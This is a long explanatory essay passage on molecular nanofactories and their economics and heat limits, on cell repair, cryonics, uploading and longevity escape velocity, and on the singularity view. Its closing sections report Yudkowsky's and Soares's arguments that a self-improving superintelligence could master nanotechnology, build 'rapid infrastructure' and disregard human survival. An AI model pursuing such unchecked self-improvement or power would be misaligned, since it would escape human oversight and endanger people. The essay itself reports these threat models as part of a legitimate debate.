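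A factory that could make all its own parts could also copy itself in about an hour. Starting from one factory, 31 doublings would produce two billion, roughly one for every household in the world. The factory would sit on a desk and depend on piped chemicals and a power supply, so it would keep the economic advantage of self-copying without being able to spread on its own. It also could not make everything. Drexler told Open Philanthropy (2015), a grant-making foundation, that his proposals did not include a "universal assembler" for any possible object, and that critics had wrongly attributed one to him.

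Several estimates of the running costs start from *Nanosystems*. The energy needed ranges from about 10^5 joules per kilogram for the most efficient mill operations to 10^8 for chemical changes, which at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour is between a third of a cent and nearly three dollars. In *The Spiral of Capability*, a chapter of their 1991 book *Unbounding the Future*, Drexler, Chris Peterson and Gayle Pergamit compare the energy to that released by burning the same weight of wood or coal, and put the cost at about a dollar a kilogram. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* cites *Nanosystems* for the view that materials would be the main cost, at 10 to 50 cents a kilogram.

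By 2006 Drexler was describing a 10-kilogram factory that would make 10 kilograms of goods "in hours or less", with raw materials at a dollar a kilogram. A square metre of solar sheeting would cost a cent, and a laptop with a billion processors about a dime. The speed would depend on the electricity supply. If making a kilogram of goods takes about as much energy as burning a kilogram of coal releases, making 10 kilograms in an hour would take more than 80 kilowatts. Most houses can't draw that much, and nearly all of it would turn into heat that the owner had to remove.

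In *Radical Abundance* (2013), Drexler made the economic case for what he called "atomically precise manufacturing" by comparing it with computing. A computer replaces a typewriter, a record player and a photographic darkroom because its tiny, fast parts can arrange bits into any pattern, and copying the pattern costs almost nothing. A nanofactory's tiny, fast parts would arrange small building blocks of matter in the same way. In a report, Drexler and Pamlin (2013) traced resource depletion, pollution, climate change and poverty to the physical limits of present-day manufacturing, and presented atomically precise manufacturing as the key to changing how things are made.

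The comparison with copying files works well for the variety of products but less well for their cost. Copying a file uses almost no material or energy, while even an advanced factory would need several kilograms of carbon to make a chair, and energy to bond it.

### The route that Freitas and Merkle published

In 2000, Freitas and Merkle started the Nanofactory Collaboration, a loose group of researchers, to work towards such a factory. Their development plan is a research proposal dated 2008/2025. *Nanofactory Roadmap* (Freitas and Merkle, 2006, updated in 2025) lists it with two companion reports on a "molecular workstation", which Freitas wrote in 2009 and 2010 and also published in 2025.

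The Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?* divides the task of building a nanofactory into four capabilities. The first is diamond mechanosynthesis, in which a tool, usually in a vacuum, approaches the workpiece, adds or removes one or more atoms, and withdraws to recharge, repeating this until it has made a part such as a gear. The second is assembling these parts into motors, arms and computers under program control. The third is doing this on millions of production lines at once, with spare lines so that one failure does not stop the rest. The fourth is software for designing and simulating all of it.

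Most of the group's work has gone into the first capability. In 2007 it finished a three-year computer study of 65 reaction sequences and nine tool tips for building diamond, graphene and the tools themselves, which included checks for plausible side reactions. The group wanted between $1 million and $5 million a year for its next five years, which would pay for early experiments and very little else. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, including Freitas and Merkle, reported laboratory work of this kind in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures* (2026). The other three capabilities remain mostly theoretical, and the group calls its list of unfinished tasks "enormous".

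Drexler would still start from engineered proteins, as he proposed in 1981, but would now attach them to frameworks of folded DNA. Freitas and Merkle consider such routes a detour. Even the people most convinced of the goal, then, have not agreed on what to build first. This doesn't count against the claim that a nanofactory is possible, since only one route has to work.

### What a dollar a kilogram buys

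In *Economic Impact of the Personal Nanofactory*, Freitas (2006) asks what would happen if nearly every household in a rich country owned a personal nanofactory. His machine weighs 10 kilograms, sells for $4,400, and makes a kilogram of goods an hour, 12 hours a day, for ten years. The purchase price adds 10 cents to each kilogram. He allows another 20 cents for taxes, licences and finance, and 70 cents for feedstock gas. The total is a dollar a kilogram, compared with $3 to $5 for bread and meat, about $100 for good shoes and about $1,000 for a good laptop.

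Some of these figures are generous. Delivered propane cost 90 cents a kilogram at the time. Most theoretical work on building diamond assumes acetylene, which sold for about $18, though Freitas calculates that the energy in its bonds is worth only $1.85. Other elements cost more. Silicon, supplied as silane gas, cost $110 a kilogram, so a product containing 1 per cent silicon would cost twice his estimate. He also has no separate entry for the electricity to run the machine, which would add another dollar if the Foresight Institute's estimate is right. At several dollars a kilogram, bread would not be far cheaper than it is now, though shoes and laptops still would be.

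Freitas also expects goods to get lighter. A car made of diamond-like material might weigh 200 kilograms instead of 2,000, and after meeting its other needs, a family of four could make up to 14 of them a year. He admits that nobody had designed objects of that size in detail.

The economics are worse for utility fog than for shoes. Hall's target price works out to about 7 cents a kilogram, but Freitas calculates that goods from a home nanofactory would cost at least 30 cents a kilogram even if materials and energy were free. The 90 tonnes of fog in a medium-sized house would cost about $6,300 at Hall's price and $90,000 at a dollar a kilogram. One home nanofactory would take about 20 years to make that much fog, which is twice the machine's working life.

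Prices have fallen this far before. Aluminium was a precious metal in 1884, when it sold for $16 a pound. A new electrical process arrived two years later, and by 1914 the price was 19 cents, though it could not fall below the cost of the electricity the process used. The metal had been expensive only because its atoms, though plentiful, were hard to extract. Freitas expects the same fall in price for caviar, pearls and the drug interferon, which all consist of common atoms. Gold would keep its price, because gold atoms are rare and no nanofactory can make them.

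### What stays scarce

Freitas supposes that over 20 years the prices of durable goods such as cars fall a hundredfold and those of non-durables such as food fivefold. In the United States in 2005, goods made up about 42 per cent of consumer spending and services 58 per cent. If the price of services stayed the same, everything an average household bought in 2005 would cost about 64 per cent as much, equivalent to a pay rise of more than half. Freitas calculates that services would grow to over 95 per cent of spending.

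Freitas replies that robots could provide the services. If nanofactories can build robots cheaply and AI can run them, the price of a haircut or a nursing shift could fall along with the price of a car. Human labour would then lose nearly all its market value too. Freitas does not pursue that last possibility, but he wonders how far people would accept services from robots alone. Some services would hold their price because customers are partly paying for a person's attention.

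Cheap production can also drive up the price of things it does not produce, such as land. Freitas describes a landowner who covers empty fields with nanofactory-made solar panels and generates electricity for a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour, while grid electricity sells for 10 cents. Other buyers rush to do the same and bid up the price of land until much of the gain has gone to the original landowners. He expects something similar with houses. Diamond walls might cut building costs tenfold, but families would spend the savings competing for plots in desirable places, such as a town's seafront, which a nanofactory cannot duplicate.

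A nanofactory could remove the practical reasons for wanting some rare things. Freitas's publication list includes a 2016 report, *The Whiskey Machine*, on reproducing fine spirits in a nanofactory. An exact copy would satisfy someone who wants the taste, but not someone who wants to own one of the last hundred bottles from a closed distillery, just as a copy of a painting doesn't satisfy a collector who wants the original.

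### Who may copy the machine

The designers expect cheap goods because machines can make machines. Yet Freitas assumes that households will not be allowed to use their nanofactories to make more nanofactories. He estimates that one might cost the manufacturer $10 to make and sell for $4,400. He thinks manufacturers would never knowingly sell a nanofactory that could copy itself, because that would end all future sales, and he expects strict protection against hackers to prevent such copying.

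Freitas's other reason is safety. A household that made its own acetylene from carbon dioxide in the air would have a system that turns air into diamond. If someone shrank that system to microscopic size, it could become a replicator that feeds on air. He therefore expects the law to require home nanofactories to use piped gas. By contrast, the "meat machine" that Drexler imagined as a student would turn grass clippings or old bicycle tires into beef.

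The design for an object could cost more than the object itself. Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded to promote nanotechnology, says that manufacturing costs would fall to tens of cents a kilogram, but its figure excludes the costs of intellectual property and regulation. Freitas mentions a business model in which the nanofactory is free and every design requires a subscription. Companies already charge for software and films that cost almost nothing to copy, so there is little reason to expect them to give away the plans for a new heart drug. But patents expire, and people share free software. Freitas expects most basic goods to be cheap, with the recipes for basic food in the public domain.

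Cheap goods are also of little use to people with no income. Freitas estimates that up to 40 per cent of workers could face stagnant wages, retraining or the loss of their jobs as manufacturing, farming and shops shrink. He proposes that the government create money and hand it out, and spends much of the paper arguing that this need not cause serious inflation. His arithmetic is plausible, but whether the payments arrive would depend on politics. The Foresight Institute's *Limits and Downsides*, a chapter of *Unbounding the Future* (1991), concedes that none of the benefits would be automatic and that wars, debt and oppression could all continue amid plenty.

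### Heat

Every working machine gives off heat, and the planet can only shed so much without warming. In *Nanomedicine*, Freitas estimates that people could safely release at most about 10^15 watts, some 80 times the world's energy use in 1998. Shared among ten billion people, that is 100 kilowatts each, enough to run about 10 kilograms of typical nanorobots continuously. Molecular arms of the kind that would do a nanofactory's assembly give off much more heat, about a megawatt per kilogram, so a person's whole share would run only 100 grams of them.

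This limit is probably too high. Spread over the Earth's surface, 10^15 watts is about 2 watts per square metre, close to the warming effect of all the carbon dioxide people have added to the air. Freitas calls his figure "fairly liberal" and says people might insist on something nearer 10^13 watts, or one kilowatt per person. Even the higher limit rules out careless use of utility fog, because a family of four would be entitled to 400 kilowatts, and a house full of fog with its computers always on would use one to two megawatts.

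Econlib's *Nanotechnology* (2004) quotes a claim that the technology could support 100 billion people at a modern American standard of living, with heat as the ultimate limit to growth. An American uses roughly 10 kilowatts of energy in all forms. Unless machines became much more efficient than today's, 100 billion people living at that standard would produce about 10^15 watts of heat, which is Freitas's limit.

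Solar power could partly solve the heat problem. Foresight Institute's *Cool energy* points out that sunlight absorbed by the ground turns into heat anyway, and that machines powered by solar panels would release only that same heat. People could therefore, in principle, use over 3,000 times as much energy as they do now without warming the planet. The reasoning is sound as long as the panels are no darker than the ground they cover, but the figure of 3,000 assumes that people capture all the sunlight the Earth's surface absorbs. With panels that are 30 per cent efficient, even 10^15 watts would take about an eighth of the world's land, roughly the area now under crops. Freitas himself proposes moving further growth into space. That would help with factories, but machines used at home would still give off their heat on Earth.

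## The case for an end to ageing and death

Designers of molecular machines expect the same machines that would make cheap goods to repair bodies as well. The various hopes of escaping death rest on different assumptions. Cell repair needs molecular machines at least as capable as those in *Nanosystems*. Low-temperature storage is meant to preserve people until such machines exist, which requires the brain's structure to survive. Uploading lets someone escape death only if a copied mind is still the same person, which is a philosophical claim as well as a technical one. Longevity escape velocity is the point at which medicine adds at least one year of remaining life for each year that passes. Reaching it needs no molecular machines, but medicine would have to improve several times faster than it does now.

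### Repairing cells

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler argues that illness, injury and old age all result from atoms in the wrong places, so a machine that can move atoms could cure them. Surgeons can see a problem and plan a repair, but their blades are enormous compared with a cell. Drug molecules are small enough, but they drift until they bump into something they fit. A cell repair machine would work at the scale of a drug and follow a plan, as a surgeon does.

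Drexler divides cell repair into five operations and finds examples of each in nature. White blood cells move through tissue, and viruses get inside cells. Antibodies recognise other molecules by touch. Digestive enzymes take molecules apart, dividing cells build every molecule they contain, and the parts of some viruses assemble themselves in solution. His machines would add computers and a library describing healthy tissue. A database of two cubic microns, about 2/1000 of a typical cell's volume, would record the type and position of every large molecule in the cell. Thousands of smaller devices, each about a tenth of a micron across, would do the repairs.

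Such machines could correct some errors that cells cannot. A cell's enzymes can repair a broken strand of DNA, but they generally can't detect an old mutation in which one letter has replaced another, because the strand looks normal. Drexler's machine would read the same stretch of DNA from three cells and correct any copy that differed from the other two. If one letter in a million is wrong in each cell, two of the three will be wrong at the same spot about three times in a trillion. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, so this would leave roughly one mistake per hundred genomes, and comparing five cells would leave almost none.

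Repairing DNA by comparing cells assumes that errors strike each cell independently. But cells inherit mutations from the cells they grew from, so neighbours often share the same error and the machine would have to compare cells from distant parts of the body. It would also need to be designed with knowledge of which differences are errors, because some are useful. Certain immune cells rearrange their own DNA to recognise infections, and a machine that "corrected" them would wipe out the patient's immunity.

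Drexler reasons that even extensive repairs can't take much more work than building a cell from scratch, which mammals do in hours. He allows days or weeks for the repairs and expects the patient, at worst, to sweat from the heat. A growing infant uses very roughly 5 megajoules to build each kilogram of tissue. At 5 megajoules per kilogram, rebuilding a 70-kilogram adult in a week would release about 580 watts, nearly six times the heat of a resting body. Rebuilding over a month would release about 135 watts, which a patient could probably bear.

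The machines' own heat is harder to deal with. Freitas's figures for typical nanorobots imply about 10 kilowatts per kilogram, so machines filling 1 per cent of the body would give off around 7 kilowatts if they all ran at once. Only about one in twenty could safely run at a time, which could stretch Drexler's estimate from weeks to a year.

Drexler considers lost information the fundamental limit. After a moderate stroke, machines could use the surviving cell structures as a guide for repair. Where those structures are gone, the machines could grow healthy new brain tissue but could not restore the memories once stored there.

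### An artificial red blood cell

Freitas has designed individual medical machines in more detail. He published his design for the respirocyte, an artificial red blood cell, in a medical journal in 1998 and stated that nobody could build it yet. *Species Respirocytes* (Freitas, 2000) describes it as a diamond-like sphere one micron across, with 18 billion structural atoms, that stores gas at 1,000 atmospheres. Twelve pumping stations around its equator run on glucose from the blood. Their rotors pick out oxygen, carbon dioxide and water molecules and move them in or out. Any one station could power the whole device, which a doctor could reprogram with sound signals from outside the body.

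Freitas claims that respirocytes could deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of natural red blood cells. An adult has a little over two litres of red cells, so about 10 millilitres of respirocytes would deliver as much oxygen. Half a litre would hold about 50 litres of oxygen, enough to keep a resting person alive for more than three hours without breathing.

The gas pressure inside a respirocyte is a compromise. An account of the design on Writings by Ray Kurzweil gives 100,000 atmospheres as a conservative working stress for flawless diamond or sapphire, but higher pressure makes a rupture more likely and more violent. Even at 1,000 atmospheres, half a litre of gas stores about as much energy as 25 grams of TNT, though this would matter only if a great many respirocytes burst together.

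Respirocytes could save somebody from drowning but would do nothing about ageing. Robots with more to do would need more power, and the blood can supply only a limited amount. Hogg (2024), of the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, calculated that tens of billions of robots could each draw hundreds of picowatts from the blood's glucose and oxygen with little effect on the oxygen level, but that a trillion would seriously deplete the oxygen in some parts of the body. At 200 picowatts each, a trillion robots would use 200 watts, about twice as much as a resting body. *Safe Bloodstream Concentration Limits for Microscale Nanorobots* (Freitas, 2025) reviews the separate problem of how many robots the blood could safely hold.

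Nobody has built a respirocyte or a cell repair machine. The closest existing devices are probably DNA-origami robots, which chemists make by mixing DNA strands whose sequences make them fold into a chosen shape. In 2018 researchers at China's National Center for Nanoscience and Technology and Arizona State University reported injecting mice with DNA tubes about 90 nanometres long that carried thrombin, an enzyme that makes blood clot. The tubes opened on contact with a protein on the blood vessels of tumours. The thrombin then cut off the tumours' blood supply, and the treated mice lived longer.

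Such a tube is about the size of one of Drexler's repair devices. Like them, it recognises its target by touch and acts only after finding it. But it has no motor, computer or power supply, and its one job is to kill tissue. Drexler expected selective destruction to come before repair, because a machine can recognise and kill a cancer cell without being able to rebuild a healthy one. The tubes are also weak evidence for his manufacturing methods, since the strands fold by themselves in solution and no machine places them.

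### Waiting in the cold

Drexler proposes biostasis, a reversible halt to all the body's chemistry, for people who are dying now and cannot wait decades for repair machines. In one version, molecular devices would enter the cells, block their metabolism, tie their structures together with chemical cross-links and displace the water. Repair machines would later undo all of this, so the process could do moderate damage without lasting harm.

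Cryonics attempts something similar with existing tools. The American physics teacher Robert Ettinger popularised it in *The Prospect of Immortality* (1964), and a team in California froze the first person, James Bedford, in January 1967. At the temperature of liquid nitrogen, −196°C, a reaction with a typical energy barrier of 50 kilojoules per mole runs more than 10^25 times slower than in a living body. A reaction that takes one second in the body would take something like a billion billion years, so it hardly matters how long the body is stored.

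The damage happens before and during cooling. Ice tears tissue, so cryonics organisations replace much of the water with chemicals that harden like glass. These chemicals are toxic and spread unevenly. In 2023 a University of Minnesota team transplanted rat kidneys that had been stored in a glassy state for up to 100 days, and the kidneys kept the rats alive. A human brain is about a thousand times heavier than a rat kidney, which makes it much harder to cool and warm evenly.

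In 2015, Robert McIntyre and Gregory Fahy tested another way to preserve brains, using those of rabbits and pigs. They pumped in glutaraldehyde, a fixative that cross-links proteins much as Drexler's devices would, and then cooled the brains. The connections between neurons looked intact under an electron microscope. But the fixative kills the brain, so reviving someone stored this way would require either machines that can undo the cross-links or copying the mind.

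Cryonics teams usually have to wait until a doctor has declared the patient dead, by which time the brain may have gone without oxygen for minutes or hours. Nobody can yet test whether the structures that hold memories are then recoverably scrambled or gone for good. Defenders of cryonics rightly reply that preservation, unlike cremation, leaves some chance of revival, however small. But that chance also depends on the storage company staying in business and on later generations wanting to revive its customers.

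### Living as a cloud

Uploading would do without the body, but it needs an extremely detailed scan of the brain. In 2025 neuroscientists published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with about 200,000 cells and half a billion connections. A human brain has more than a million times that volume. A wiring map also leaves out much of the chemistry that affects how neurons respond.

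Hall told io9 that a cloud of foglets would be his first choice of body, a wish he had already expressed in the title of his 2001 essay, *What I Want to Be When I Grow Up, Is a Cloud*. On his figures, the fog might also do the thinking. A person-sized cloud of about 70 litres would contain some 70 billion foglets, each executing a billion instructions a second, for a total of 7 × 10^19 instructions a second. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith put the computing needed to match a brain between 10^13 and 10^17 operations a second. One of those operations could take many of a foglet's simple instructions, but even at the high end the cloud could execute about 700 instructions for each operation, which is probably enough.

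Messages passed from foglet to foglet at 50 metres a second would travel about as fast as signals in many human nerves. The cloud could spread out, but it would think more slowly as it did. If it were a kilometre wide, a message would take 20 seconds to cross it.

Uploading helps a person live on only if the mind in the computer is still that person. People who expect to survive it usually think of a person as a pattern of memories, character and habits of thought. On this view, a mind in a new machine is still the same mind, just as a reprinted novel is still the same novel. The body replaces many of its atoms over a lifetime, so keeping the same matter can't be what makes someone the same person.

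Suppose the scan leaves the original unharmed. The copy wakes up in the computer, but the original will live no longer than before. Destroying the original during the scan would not obviously make the copy any more the same person. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit accepted that one person cannot be identical to two, but he denied that identity is what people should care about. He thought that having a future person with the right connections to one's memories and intentions is about as good as ordinary survival. Others hold that a person is a living animal or a particular brain, in which case no copy would be the same person.

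In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec imagined a surgeon replacing a patient's brain piece by piece while the patient stayed awake. Each step seems survivable, and two versions of the patient never exist at the same time. But the result could be identical to a copy made all at once, so anyone who accepts only the gradual method has to explain why the speed matters. An experiment would not settle whether the patient had survived, because a faithful copy would remember being the original and report having survived.

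### Nine months a year

Longevity escape velocity avoids this dispute because it keeps the original body. The British gerontologist Aubrey de Grey (2004) explained the arithmetic in *Escape Velocity*. At the ages when most people die, the risk of dying rises by about 10 per cent with each year of age. If medicine also cut the risk at every age by about 10 per cent a year, the two changes would cancel out, and a woman of 70 would face the same risk at 80 and at 100 as she does today. In symbols, if the death rate at age x in year t is A·e^(gx − rt), a person's own death rate grows at g − r a year and stops rising when r equals g.

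24 Канал's *Футуролог каже, що вже скоро тривалість життя зростатиме швидше, ніж ми старіємо* (2026) quotes figures from a US government life table, in which a man of 60 has 21.79 years left on average and a man of 61 has 21.04. His remaining life expectancy falls by only nine months over the year because he has survived a year in which some men of his age died. If medical progress adds five months during that year, he has 21.46 years left at 61. If it adds nine months, he still has 21.79, and if it adds a full year, he has 22.04.

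Life tables do not allow for future falls in death rates, so a man whose remaining life expectancy stayed at 21.79 years as he aged would live much longer than that. If his risk of dying stayed at roughly 1.2 per cent a year, he could expect more than 80 further years.

De Grey expected this to take a series of treatments. He proposed repairing seven kinds of damage that build up in the body, and supposed that the first therapies would extend healthy life by 30 per cent, giving their first users about 20 more years in which better therapies could arrive. People slightly too old for the first therapies would die at a fairly normal age, while slightly younger people might never become frail. He thought that if death rates kept falling by 10 per cent a year, the first person to reach 1,000 would probably be only five to ten years younger than the first to reach 150.

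Each round of therapy has to be ready in time, and nobody knows what goes wrong in a 130-year-old body. De Grey wrote that effective human therapies were probably at least 25 years away and could take 100. He thought it highly likely that, with good funding, researchers could within ten years triple the remaining lifespan of mice by treating them from middle age. Ten years passed without this result, but he also did not get the funding he asked for.

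The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil expects escape velocity much sooner, as one stage in a larger merger of people and machines. He wrote in Fortune that "the most diligent and informed people" would reach it by around 2030. 24 Канал quotes him as saying that people will start getting back a full year for each year lived in 2029. Most reports in 2026 give 2032. *Год прожит — год возвращён* (Antipov, 2026) links that forecast to a February interview in *Boston Magazine*, and *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’* (Gefen, 2026) repeated it in July, when Kurzweil was 78. Reports also differ on how much time he thinks science now returns per year, with Business Today (2026) giving about five months and 24 Канал giving four.

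Kurzweil expects a jump because of AI. Computer models could screen millions of molecules and simulate their effects, whereas laboratories now test a few at a time. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, also expects AI to greatly speed up medicine.

### The record so far

S. Jay Olshansky, an epidemiologist at the University of Illinois Chicago, calls escape velocity "voodoo demography". He predicted in 1990 that life expectancy would level off at around 85. In 2024 he and his colleagues published a test of that prediction. They used death rates from 1990 to 2019 in Hong Kong, the United States and the eight countries where people live longest, which Healio (2024) lists as Australia, France, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland.

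Life expectancy at birth in Hong Kong and those eight countries rose by an average of 6.5 years over the period, or about 2.7 months a year. Progress slowed in almost all the places studied, according to Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit*. The researchers also found that each extra year of life expectancy requires a larger cut in death rates than the last. They thought it unlikely that more than 15 per cent of women and 5 per cent of men would reach 100, as sportärztezeitung reports. According to the physician Peter Attia, they defined radical life extension as a gain of 0.3 years per year, less than a third of the gain Kurzweil expects.

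Much of the slowdown in life expectancy gains is due to rich countries having already prevented most deaths among the young. Saving a baby adds about 80 years of life, while saving an 85-year-old adds perhaps six. Since the risk of dying rises by about 10 per cent with each year of age, halving the death rate at every age adds only about seven years to life expectancy.

Life expectancy in a given year can dip for temporary reasons, so Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025), in *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, followed people in 23 rich countries by year of birth. In the leading countries, life expectancy rose by 0.46 years per birth year from 1900 to 1938, and at that pace people born in 1980 would live to 100 on average. Six forecasting methods gave gains of only 0.22 to 0.29 years per birth year for people born between 1939 and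 2000, and no birth year reached an average of 100 in any of the forecasts. Some of the methods had underestimated earlier generations, but not by enough to explain the whole gap. In Switzerland, 70 per cent of the slowdown came from ages under 20, for which the study used recorded deaths rather than forecasts.

*Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues, 2026), the newest large study, has less gloomy results. It covers 450 regions of western Europe with about 400 million people. From 2005 to 2019, gains in life expectancy slowed in the regions that were already behind, largely because of deaths between the ages of 55 and 74. In the regions with the highest life expectancy, gains held steady at about 2.5 months a year for men and 1.5 for women. This counts against a hard ceiling just above present lifespans. But Kurzweil's forecast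 depends on a sharp acceleration, and even the gains in the best regions did not accelerate and are well short of the nine months a year that the man of 60 needs.

All these figures describe a period in which doctors treated heart disease and cancer, not ageing itself, as William Mair, who studies the biology of ageing at Harvard, points out in Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits—for now* (2024). The studies are strong evidence that ordinary medical progress will not reach escape velocity, but they cannot show whether the limit will hold against untried treatments, such as a drug that slows ageing. Olshansky largely agrees. In UIC's *Despite medical advances, life expectancy gains are slowing*, he calls the limit "a glass ceiling, not a brick wall" and argues for more research on slowing ageing.

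### Treatments for ageing itself

Animal experiments give some reason for hope. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* recounts that silencing a single gene can nearly double a worm's lifespan, and mice on 20 to 30 per cent fewer calories also live longer. De Grey himself doubted that results like the one in underfed mice would extend human life by the same proportion. Outliving a famine by a few months adds a large fraction to a mouse's life, but he expected people to gain little more than the same few months.

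Human trials have only begun. Senolytics are drugs that remove worn-out cells that have stopped dividing. Antipov reports that they have not yet been convincingly shown to extend human life. A more ambitious approach uses Yamanaka factors, proteins that can turn an adult cell back into a stem cell. The aim is to stop the process partway, so that the cell becomes younger but keeps its function. According to the blog post *The 2026 Horizon of Life Extension and Mind Uploading* (2026), US regulators cleared the first human trial of such a treatment in early 2026. The treatment, ER-100, is intended to restore vision in people with glaucoma.

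Success there would be important evidence that reprogramming can work in a living person. Treating a whole body would still be a long way off, and cells reprogrammed too far can form tumours. The bioethics article *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension* argues that reprogramming is unlikely to let people live as long as they like, because the body's systems are so interdependent that slowing ageing is likely to cause serious side effects.

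AI may find promising drugs quickly, but researchers still have to test them. Olshansky holds that if a treatment promises 20 more years of life, researchers need evidence that people lived those years. Mair thinks scientists can already measure whether a person is ageing faster or slower than their calendar age would suggest, which could shorten trials if the measurements predict survival.

Kurzweil's date is easier to check than any single drug. If escape velocity reached whole populations in 2032, death rates at 70 and 80 would start falling by around 10 per cent a year, and national statistics would show the fall within two or three years. If it reached only the "most diligent", it would be much harder to distinguish from the ordinary good health of rich and careful people.

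### Accidents

Kurzweil accepts that if ageing ended, people would still die from accidents, violence, disasters and infections. *Should we treat aging as a disease?* quotes a definition of "medical immortality" that also rules out death from infection, but even the medically immortal "can still be killed".

If the risk of dying is the same every year, average remaining life is one divided by that risk. Accidents, suicide and homicide together kill a little under 1 in 1,000 Americans a year. If the total risk of dying stayed at 1 in 1,000 a year, people would live another 1,000 years on average. Half would be dead within about 690 years, and about 1 in 22,000 would live another 10,000 years. Somebody who had lived 900 years could still expect another 1,000, because the risk would not rise with age.

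The real average could be higher or lower than 1,000 years. Many fatal accidents today are falls among frail old people, which youthful bodies would mostly survive, but infections would add to the risk. People who expected to live that long might also drive more carefully. Halving the risk of death would double the average to 2,000 years.

In *Fortune*, Kurzweil also looks forward to backing up the mind as people now back up their files. Someone who died in a crash could then return with everything up to the last backup, if the restored copy was the same person.

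## The singularity view and the part nanotechnology plays in it

Kurzweil's dates for escape velocity depend on the broader claim that machines smarter than people will soon do most of the research. If so, nanofactories and utility fog could also come much sooner. Drexler, Freitas and Hall argued that their designs could work, but each design still needs an enormous amount of engineering, which writers about the singularity expect superintelligence to do.

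Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California make perhaps the best modern case for this in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They dread the result and want governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

Visions of nanotechnology start from the observation that tiny, programmable factories that copy themselves already exist in nature. An alga, for example, is a factory about a micron wide that runs on sunlight and can copy itself in under a day. Its ribosomes build whatever protein the instructions on a strand of RNA specify.

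Yudkowsky and Soares then argue that engineers could do much better than nature. Evolution makes small changes, each of which has to help the organism immediately, so it gets stuck with bad layouts. In a giraffe, the nerve from the brain to the voice box runs about fifteen feet, down the neck and back up, because it follows a route that was short in fish. Evolution also builds mostly from proteins, whose shape depends on weak forces, while a designer could choose something as strong as diamond.

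No particular design has to succeed. Yudkowsky and Soares think Freitas's artificial red blood cell might well fail as he designed it, but this wouldn't show that every artificial cell would fail. They think finding a design that works is mainly a matter of thinking. They expect a superintelligence to think at least 10,000 times faster than a person, so it would do a year's thinking in 53 minutes or less.

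The conclusion depends heavily on this last step. The facts about algae and giraffes are undisputed, but Yudkowsky and Soares say only that their "best guess" is that a superintelligence could master nanotechnology. They think so partly because they do not expect the testing to take long.

### The Extropians

Much of this argument took shape in the 1990s on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of technological optimists based in California and led by the philosopher Max More. They used "extropy" to mean growth in intelligence, energy, opportunity and other things they valued.

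In *The Extropian Principles*, More (1996) called for an unlimited lifespan and for research into any plausible way of conquering death, including biostasis and uploading. He expected nanotechnology, biotechnology and space travel to remove the limits on resources if markets were free. The first ten books on his reading list, which he thought would convey much of the Extropian outlook, include Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, Moravec's *Mind Children* and a novel by Ayn Rand.

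Utility fog suited this group. Its magazine, *Extropy*, ran an essay by Hall on the subject in 1994. Under Hall's "agoric" control, the fog's programs would bargain like traders. This was also close to the politics of More, who cited such computer markets, along with evolution and the free market, as examples of "spontaneous order".

More wanted his followers to act rather than wait for rescue. He warned that people who trust God, the state or extraterrestrials to solve their problems become passive. *Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998) quotes a passage in which More has no doubt that human-level AI will arrive but finds an immediate jump from there to vastly superhuman thinkers "doubtful". That jump is the step that matters most for the singularity.

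Moravec was more confident. He built robots at Carnegie Mellon University and thought of intelligent machines as humanity's descendants, which would eventually outgrow their parents. To let such minds handle objects, he proposed the bush robot, whose limbs branch again and again until they end in trillions of nanoscale fingers. A limb that split in two 40 times would have about a trillion. In a 1999 report for NASA, he guessed that the technology would take half a century to develop. Like the fog, the bush robot relies on a vast number of tiny parts, but they all belong to one body, so it would not have to coordinate a swarm.

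### Three years to infinity

Yudkowsky came to the Extropians as a teenager. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998), he recalls borrowing Vinge's *True Names* from a library and reaching a sentence about the point where human history passes beyond our understanding. He had daydreamed about immortality and the galaxy until then, and he decided on the spot how he would spend the rest of his life. In *Sites*, Yudkowsky (1996) announced an essay whose "Interim Meaning Of Life" was to reach the singularity as fast as possible.

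Ten days later Yudkowsky wrote to a man who had praised nanotechnology in *Fortune* magazine. The message, *Nanotechnology: Just the beginning*, said the man had noticed only the "materialist Utopia" and missed the more powerful part, the enhancement of intelligence. He argued that computers double in power every 18 months, and that once they do the research themselves, a doubling takes 18 months of *their* time and makes them think twice as fast. The doublings would then take 18 months, 9 months, 4.5 months and so on. This infinite series adds up to 36 months, so computing power would go to infinity three years after computers matched human researchers.

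Yudkowsky calculated a date from two more numbers, 10^17 operations a second for the brain and 10^12 for the computers of 1996. Closing that gap takes about 17 doublings, or 25 years, which leads to 2021. Another three years gives 2024, and he wrote "approximately 2025". In the same message he called these arguments "totally implausible", so he did not mean the calculation as a serious model. But it shows the reasoning clearly, including where it can fail.

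The series adds up to three years only if everything involved in making a better computer speeds up along with the thinking. Suppose thinking takes 12 of the 18 months, and building factories and waiting for machines takes the other 6, however fast the thinking becomes. The doubling time then falls towards six months but never below it. Computers would still improve a thousandfold every five years, but their power would never become infinite.

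Nanotechnology would help fill this gap. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky describes a self-improving AI in terms of its intelligence, efficiency and power (meaning hardware). A more intelligent AI can write more efficient code, which makes it more intelligent again. Its hardware grows only slowly, though, until it is clever enough to design better circuits, help with nanomanufacturing or solve protein folding. He calls the resulting ability to build things quickly "rapid infrastructure". An AI with this ability could make new hardware almost as fast as it could design it.

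He thought the fate of humanity would then depend on whether superintelligences needed our atoms, whether they valued people and, if they did, whether they would upgrade us by force. If they needed the atoms and did not value people, he wrote, "we're dead". He admitted that he did not have "the vaguest idea" of the answers.

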